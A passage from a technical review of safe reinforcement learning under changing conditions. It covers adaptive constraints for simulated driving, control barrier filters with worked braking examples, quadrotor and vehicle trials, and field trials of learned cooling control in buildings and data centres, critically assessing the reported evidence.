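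Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on a cart that has to swing up a pole without overshooting, and on a robot that brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. The length of the pole, the two masses and the patient's head movements changed at random between episodes. Over ten seeds, CASRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than a method that retrains its model at every step. Most of the remaining violations on the pole task happened when the length and masses were furthest from their values in the first simulator. On the medicine task, they happened mainly when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

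CASRL reacts to conditions after the episode has begun. It does not forecast the next episode's conditions, and a forecast would not have helped in these tests because each episode's conditions were drawn independently.

### Adjusting constraints to traffic

Three 2026 papers by Tomashevskiy add forecasts. All three use the same main test, in which a simulated car has to merge onto a motorway, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise form the *context*, which changes over time.

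Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, presents LILAC+, which combines three constraints.

1. The *context-based* constraint requires larger gaps and lower closing speeds when it expects heavier or more aggressive traffic.
2. The *adaptation-speed* constraint compares the forecast rate of change with the largest recent change from which the agent recovered safely. If the forecast change is faster, it tightens the limits.
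3. The *budget* constraint divides the remaining safety allowance by the number of steps left, lowers the result when risk is high, and blocks any action whose predicted cost is above it.

The budget rule is strict at first. With an allowance of 3 and 100 steps left, the threshold is 0.03 per step. If every violation counts as 1 against the allowance, the rule blocks all violations until only three steps remain.

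Under strong changes, an agent without constraints had 165.10 violations on average, one with fixed constraints had 4.76, and LILAC+ had 1.55. Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations, and adapting them prevented two thirds of the rest. The average reward was 177.56 without constraints, 119.48 with fixed constraints, and 109.70 with LILAC+.

LILAC+'s context detector reads the context directly from the simulator, so the experiment does not test whether a car could recognise the conditions itself. The reported standard deviation of 0.01 makes sense only if each run's result is already an average, because whole-number violation counts with a mean of 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. In the ablation, the combination of all three constraints had the fewest violations, but the paper gives this result in words and a chart, without a table of numbers.

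### When the environment changes too fast

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) develops the adaptation-speed idea separately. A neural network infers the context from recent movements and forecasts it ten updates ahead. When the distance between the current and forecast contexts exceeds a calibrated limit on the changes from which the agent has recovered in training, the method treats ordinary learning as too slow.

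It then intervenes in two ways. A *shield* lowers the limit on permitted risk and replaces any action whose risk exceeds that limit with the safest available one. A *reward adjustment* subtracts a penalty for risky actions while the agent learns. Both interventions grow in proportion to how far the ratio of the forecast distance to C exceeds 1. If C is 2 and the forecast distance is 3, the ratio is 1.5 and the excess is 0.5.

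The ablation used ten seeds for each version. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation in the first 1,000 steps after a change, in the worst 1,000 steps of the run, and from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change.

| Version | Early | Worst period | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither intervention | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Reward adjustment only | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Shield only | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
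| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The combined version had the lowest early rate, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the shield alone. The shield alone did better on the other two measures, so the case for adding the reward adjustment is weak.

Some of these numbers also reflect an error or an unstated difference in method. The early rate averages over periods of 1,000 steps, so it cannot be higher than the rate in the worst 1,000 steps, but the reported early rate is higher for the two versions with a single intervention.

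The test also does not measure recovery from a single change, because the context had a 50% chance of switching at every step. Each early period therefore contained hundreds of further switches, and the chance of going even ten steps without one was about 0.1%. Tomashevskiy acknowledges this overlap but does not report how well the car performed its task. An agent that avoided violations by barely moving would score well on all three measures.

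### Forecasts with an allowance for error

In Tomashevskiy's third paper, on forecast-context constraints, the traffic context stays fixed during an episode. The method, FC-Goal, infers the context from the first few movements, forecasts the contexts of later episodes and puts a range of plausible values around each forecast. It uses conformal prediction to set the width of this range from past forecast errors. For each possible sequence of actions, it then makes a deliberately low prediction of the distance to other cars. The car follows a sequence only if the predicted distance is large enough for every context in the range, and otherwise takes a cautious action such as braking.

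The unconstrained agents crashed more when the context changed more often. With one learning algorithm, their collision rate rose from 5.6% with no changes to 19.1% when the context had a 50% chance of changing between episodes. With FC-Goal, the collision rate stayed below 1% at every rate of change.

An ablation compared the full method with simpler versions at a 30% chance of change. The collision rate was 17.5% without constraints, 6.7% with a fixed constraint, 2.7% with one based on the current context, 2.0% with forecasts alone and 0.2% with the full method. Most of the improvement over the context-based constraint came from allowing for errors in the forecast. The full method also earned slightly more reward than driving without constraints. These are averages over only three seeds, and the table does not report how much the results varied.

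The fixed constraint removed 62% of collisions here but 97% of violations in the LILAC+ experiment. The two papers use different measures and kinds of change, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the benefit of an adaptive constraint still depends on how good the fixed alternative is.

Tomashevskiy also tested FC-Goal on a motorway, an intersection and a racetrack, and reports that it reduced collisions by 92 to 97%. The summary gives motorway collision rates of 11.76% without the constraints and 0.34% with them, but these are exactly the averages of the detailed results for merging. It gives 14.76% and 1.88% for merging, so the two rows may have been swapped. If so, the reduction on the motorway was 87%.

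A theorem for FC-Goal shows that if the true context lies outside the calibrated range with probability at most α, and each distance prediction is too high with probability at most q, then the chance of coming too close to another car within n steps is at most α + nq. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, the bound is 15%. The bounds for successive 10-step periods add up, so keeping the risk below 5% for 1,000 steps would require α + 10q to be at most 0.05%. The theorem also assumes that the car always finds an acceptable sequence of actions, so it does not cover the fallback.

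### Outside the simulated changes

Experiments in simulation measure how much an algorithm actually violates its constraints, while a theorem gives only an upper bound, which is often very loose. They can also reveal problems that a bound on the total violation would not show, such as the sudden rise in CPO's cost when the arm's task changed.

But a few runs provide little evidence about rare failures. If a robot stayed within its limits in all five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. More seeds would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the changes that the simulator includes. HalfCheetah loses a whole leg or none, so its results don't show how a robot would cope with a joint that gradually stiffens. The driving tests vary traffic, noise and road layout, but not the car's brakes.

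These experiments also differ from real use in that the times of the changes are known. EWC relies on this timing to save the weights and their importance at the end of each task. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler changes to require less relearning but to be harder to detect. They did not test what happens when a change is detected late or missed, and they leave for future work constraints that a robot must never violate.

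## Action filters and trials on physical systems

Engineers often put an *action filter* between the learner and the motors to keep a robot out of forbidden states at every step. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a state from which the robot can no longer avoid danger. Even an untrained learner can then control the robot safely if the filter's model of the robot is good enough.

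A *shield* is a filter built from a formal model with a finite number of states. Suppose a delivery robot has 12 units of charge, uses one per move and is 11 moves from its charger. A move away from the charger would leave 11 units for a journey of 12 moves, so the shield blocks it.

*Reachability analysis* extends this calculation to continuous motion. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) treat the model's error as an opponent that pushes the robot towards danger as hard as an assumed bound allows. They calculate in advance the *safe set*, which contains every state from which the robot can stay out of danger forever against this opponent. The learner may take any action inside the set, and a safe controller takes over at the boundary.

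A *predictive filter* simulates each proposed action followed by a backup plan, such as braking to a standstill, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole set. If the simulated path is safe, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup plan from the previous step, which passed the same check. *SAFTER* (2026) uses backup plans of limited length for robot navigation.

Filters also differ in the action they substitute. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes one type that switches to a fallback action when it predicts a violation and another that picks an action as close as possible to the proposed one.

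### A car approaching an obstacle

A *control barrier function* h gives every state a safety margin, which is negative in unsafe states. The filter permits an action only if

h(k + 1) − h(k) ≥ −η · h(k),

where k counts time steps and η is a constant between 0 and 1. The margin may therefore shrink by at most a share η per step. If it starts at or above zero, it can never become negative.

For a car that can slow down by b metres per second every second, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2b). A suitable barrier function is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance:

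h = distance − v²/(2b).

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s detects an obstacle 14 m ahead, and its maximum braking deceleration b is 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 10 m, so the margin h is 4 m. With η = 0.1 and ten steps a second, h must be at least 3.6 m after the next step. Continuing at the same speed would reduce h to 3 m, so the filter rejects that action. Braking at 3 m/s² is just enough to satisfy the condition, and braking at the full 5 m/s² would keep h at 4 m.

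The value of η determines how early the filter intervenes. With η = 0.1, a car that sees the obstacle from far away has to start slowing down 20 m from it, and never needs to brake harder than about 3.8 m/s². With η = 1, the car can keep its speed until it is 10 m away, but must then brake fully all the way to the obstacle.

### The same car with weaker brakes

The calculation assumes the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and they slow it at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 m. A car that starts braking 10 m from the obstacle hits it at 4.5 m/s, although it satisfied the barrier condition at every step until it began to brake. The table shows what happens when the car brakes fully at the last moment its filter allows.

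| Braking assumed | Full braking begins at | True braking 5 m/s² | True braking 4 m/s² | True braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | just stops | hits at 4.5 m/s | hits at 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | stops 2.5 m short | just stops | hits at 5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | stops 6.7 m short | stops 4.2 m short | just stops |

The guarantee holds only if the car can brake at least as hard as assumed, though a smaller η provides some reserve. With η = 0.1 and assumed braking of 5 m/s², the car never needs more than 3.8 m/s², so it still stops in time if its true braking is 4 m/s². If its true braking is only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 2.7 m/s.

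In a predictive filter, small errors in the model accumulate over the simulated path. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, use a bound on this accumulation. If the model is wrong by at most ε in each step, and each step can multiply existing errors by up to L, the prediction j steps ahead is wrong by at most

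ε(L^j − 1)/(L − 1).

With an error of 5 cm per step and L = 1.1, the bound is about 80 cm after ten steps. The controller keeps this much extra distance from the obstacle. If a change doubles the error per step, the required distance also doubles, and a controller that still uses the old value may collide.

A filter can fail even when its model is correct if the constraints change too quickly. If another car pulls out 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s and stops, no action can prevent a collision. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that a safe action exists from every permitted state, which limits how fast the constraints can change. For humanoid robots, *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter that approximately minimises the predicted peak harm when it finds no safe action.

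### Updating the bound during operation

A filter can also estimate the disturbance from data. If the car commands braking of 2 m/s² and slows by only 1.2 m/s², the brakes may have lost 40% of their strength, and the filter can recalculate its margin with b = 3. This measurement is available only when the car brakes, so it may come too late if the car has not braked since the road became wet.

Fisac and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance in each state and how uncertain that estimate is. They assume the disturbance stays within the 95% interval around the estimate. Calculating a new safe set from this interval took about two seconds in their experiment and can take minutes for more complex systems.

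Between these calculations, the filter checks whether new measurements still agree with the old bound. If they move the estimate by one standard deviation without changing its uncertainty, the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound falls from 95% to 83%. A move of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. When the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the robot is well inside the safe set. The learner regains control once the probability recovers.

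Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the bound to hold at every state with one particular safety margin. For example, if the car's brakes work as assumed whenever h is exactly 3 m, the safe controller can stop h from falling below 3 m, and model errors closer to the obstacle do not matter. Checking this condition in real time requires too much computation, so in their experiments they checked only the current state, which gives a weaker guarantee that covers the immediate future.

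### Trials on robots and vehicles

Fisac and colleagues tested their filter on small quadrotor helicopters that learned to follow a changing target height. The researchers set the constraints, which were to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The filter's fallback was the safe controller.

In the first flight, the learner started untrained in mid-air, and its first action was to let the quadrotor fall. The filter, which assumed a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s², applied full thrust in time. After about 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed its target, and it never crashed. Frequent interventions slowed learning at first because the learner could not observe the results of the actions the filter overrode.

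In the second flight, which tested the updates, the filter calculated a safe set that was too large after 10 seconds of data. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the confidence check repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data later corrected the set.

In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan after about 45 seconds, creating a disturbance the model did not include. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even though its filter allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². With the check, it detected the airflow and stayed away from the affected area. This is direct evidence that a filter can fail when its assumption about disturbances is wrong, and that monitoring the assumption can help, but it comes from only one flight with the check and one without.

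Newer trials use more complex robots. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone, in runs of up to 30 seconds. The filter modelled the drone as flying straight, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random times. In one run, a robot with a reachability filter collided, while one with the paper's method avoided the drone. The paper's method also had the highest safety rate of those tested.

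*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports ten runs per method with a wheeled robot among randomly placed obstacles. Its learned barrier filters, trained only on synthetic data, did much better than predictive controllers. *SAFTER* used 30 physical trials on each map. Samples of this size can reveal large differences between methods, but they cannot rule out a failure rate of several percent. *FAITH* demonstrated its filter on a humanoid with 29 joints, which recovered from a light push without touching nearby boxes. The demonstration produced no safety statistics.

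Some learners come to depend on their filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) found in simulation that a policy trained behind a filter did much worse without it, unless the reward also penalised unsafe actions. In one comparison, *SAFTER* succeeded in 99.7% of runs with its filter and 95.1% without it. Removing a filter because it rarely intervenes may therefore cause many more failures.

Zhang and colleagues used two real vehicles to test constraints that change over time. Their method builds a repelling force into the policy instead of using a separate filter. The force grows as the vehicle approaches a limit, and the method predicts several steps ahead to check how the limits will move. The researchers set the limits and enlarged the obstacles to allow for model errors.

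The first vehicle was a small wheeled robot with a policy learned in advance. It drove at 0.7 m/s and overtook another robot moving along the same path at 0.3 m/s. The second was a HongQi electric car, which learned while it drove. Its limits were the road edges at first and tightened when it came near an obstacle. Both vehicles avoided collisions, but avoiding obstacles was easier than in ordinary traffic because the small robot received the other robot's position by radio and the car had the obstacles' locations beforehand. The comparison with other safe learning algorithms took place only in simulation.

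### Trials in buildings and data centres

Trials on cooling systems have lasted much longer. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learner at a university and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each trial ran for three months, and the learner mostly alternated daily with the existing controller. It reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

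The researchers worked with the facility managers and Trane, which supplied the building controls, to define 59 limits on actions, such as the permitted range of a water temperature setting, and 24 limits on later sensor readings. The system could guarantee the action limits by never sending a forbidden command. For the sensor limits, ten neural networks predicted the readings over the next 15 minutes, and the system discarded any action whose average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, an action passes with a standard deviation of 0.3°F but not with 0.7°F.

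The existing controller took over if the learner exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and staff could switch to it at any time. Trane then had to turn the learner back on by hand.

The learner violated some limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and others conflicted with each other and left no permitted action. The team relaxed such limits during the trial. The violation rate therefore depended partly on how people had written the constraints.

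The environment also changed. Dirt gradually reduces a chiller's efficiency, cleaning restores it at once, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. The researchers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used for the constraint, so the learner set the chiller to 47°F and met the 45°F limit. That was correct if the constraint sensor was accurate, but if that sensor had drifted instead, the water would have been too warm and the system would have recorded no violation.

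*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy controlled cooling units for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 and made cooling 14 to 21% more efficient. The air in the cold aisles stayed below the operator's limit of 25°C throughout. If violations occur at random at a constant rate, this record is compatible with a rate of up to about one a month.

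The policy had no action filter. It learned from past operating records and received a penalty for each sensor in proportion to

ln(1 + e^(T − limit)),

where T is the temperature. This is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it, so the penalty begins before a violation occurs. The operator reduced the risk by allowing the policy to control four units at first, then six, then all ten or eleven in a room. The longest continuous run lasted 14 days with four units, and the longest reported run with all units lasted just over two days.

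The conventional controller also kept the air below 25°C during a 14-day comparison, so the limit was not hard to meet. In six-hour tests at a small test facility with a stricter limit of 22°C, two other learning algorithms saved energy but exceeded the limit, while the policy of Zhan and colleagues had no violations.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting a learner's actions reduced overheating much more than adding penalties to the reward did. It also notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed. The 2,000 hours without a violation are therefore good evidence about one policy in two rooms, but weak evidence that a penalty is enough elsewhere.

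### Is a coarse model enough?

Filters need a model of the system, and a common objection is that reinforcement learning was supposed to make one unnecessary. Fisac and colleagues reply that designers always know something about their system, and that an approximate model with a conservative error bound can be enough. Their quadrotor experiment supports this, since the filter used only height and vertical speed and treated everything else as a disturbance, while the learner needed no model.

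Planning for the worst case reduces performance. A car that assumes braking of 3 m/s² must keep 16.7 m free at 10 m/s, even if its brakes can stop it in 10 m. If it assumed 1 m/s², it would need 50 m and could hardly drive in a city. If the uncertainty bound is too wide, the safe set may be empty.

Standard reachability calculations also become impractical as the number of variables grows. For robots with many joints, researchers train neural networks to approximate the safe set, but the approximation removes the formal guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that such a filter still greatly reduced violations in simulation. In the buildings, Luo and colleagues considered a detailed physical model too expensive to develop for every site, so they could guarantee the limits on actions but not on temperatures.

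The reply is therefore convincing where a few measurable quantities, such as distance, speed and braking, determine the danger. It is much weaker for a humanoid robot in a crowd, because nobody can reliably bound what people will do.

### What the field trials measured

There is little field evidence. The robot trials lasted seconds or minutes, and the longer trials covered two cooling plants and one data centre. Luo and colleagues mention three earlier physical trials of learned control of heating or cooling, in a single room, on one office floor and in 20 houses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

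Google's data centres are a less certain case. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that a reported 40% cut in cooling energy lacked peer review and reproducibility. The economics survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning. That seems too strict, because Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, state that their core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres. But their statement does not show how often the data centres exceeded their limits.

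None of these trials tested the theoretical regret and violation bounds. Measuring regret requires knowing the best policy for the changing system, but the researchers could only compare the learner with existing controllers or other algorithms. They also did not measure a variation budget or a feasibility margin.

The trials were also too short. In three months of alternating days, a learner controls a building for about 45 days. If each day is an episode, a violation bound of 10√K would allow a total violation of 67. The two-speed machine would reach only 31.5 even if it ran fast every day, so 45 days are too few to test a learner against the bound.
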